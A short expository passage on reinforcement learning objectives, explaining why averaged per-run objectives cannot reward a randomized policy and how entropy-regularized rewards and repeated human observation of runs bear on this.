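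A second kind of intention concerns the distribution of runs. Suppose the designer wants the robot's first turn to be unpredictable, so it should go left in half of its runs and right in the other half. Satisfaction probability is an average over runs, so a robot that tosses a coin at the start can't score higher than the better of two robots, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. The same is true of any objective that scores each run and takes the average, including discounted reward. Among the objectives that Subramani and colleagues compare, regularized rewards avoid this by adding a term that depends on the probabilities of the agent's actions, such as an entropy bonus.

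Human judgement has the same limitation if people see only one run at a time. A designer needs about 100 runs of the same policy to detect, by a margin of two standard errors, that a robot goes left 60 per cent of the time instead of 50.
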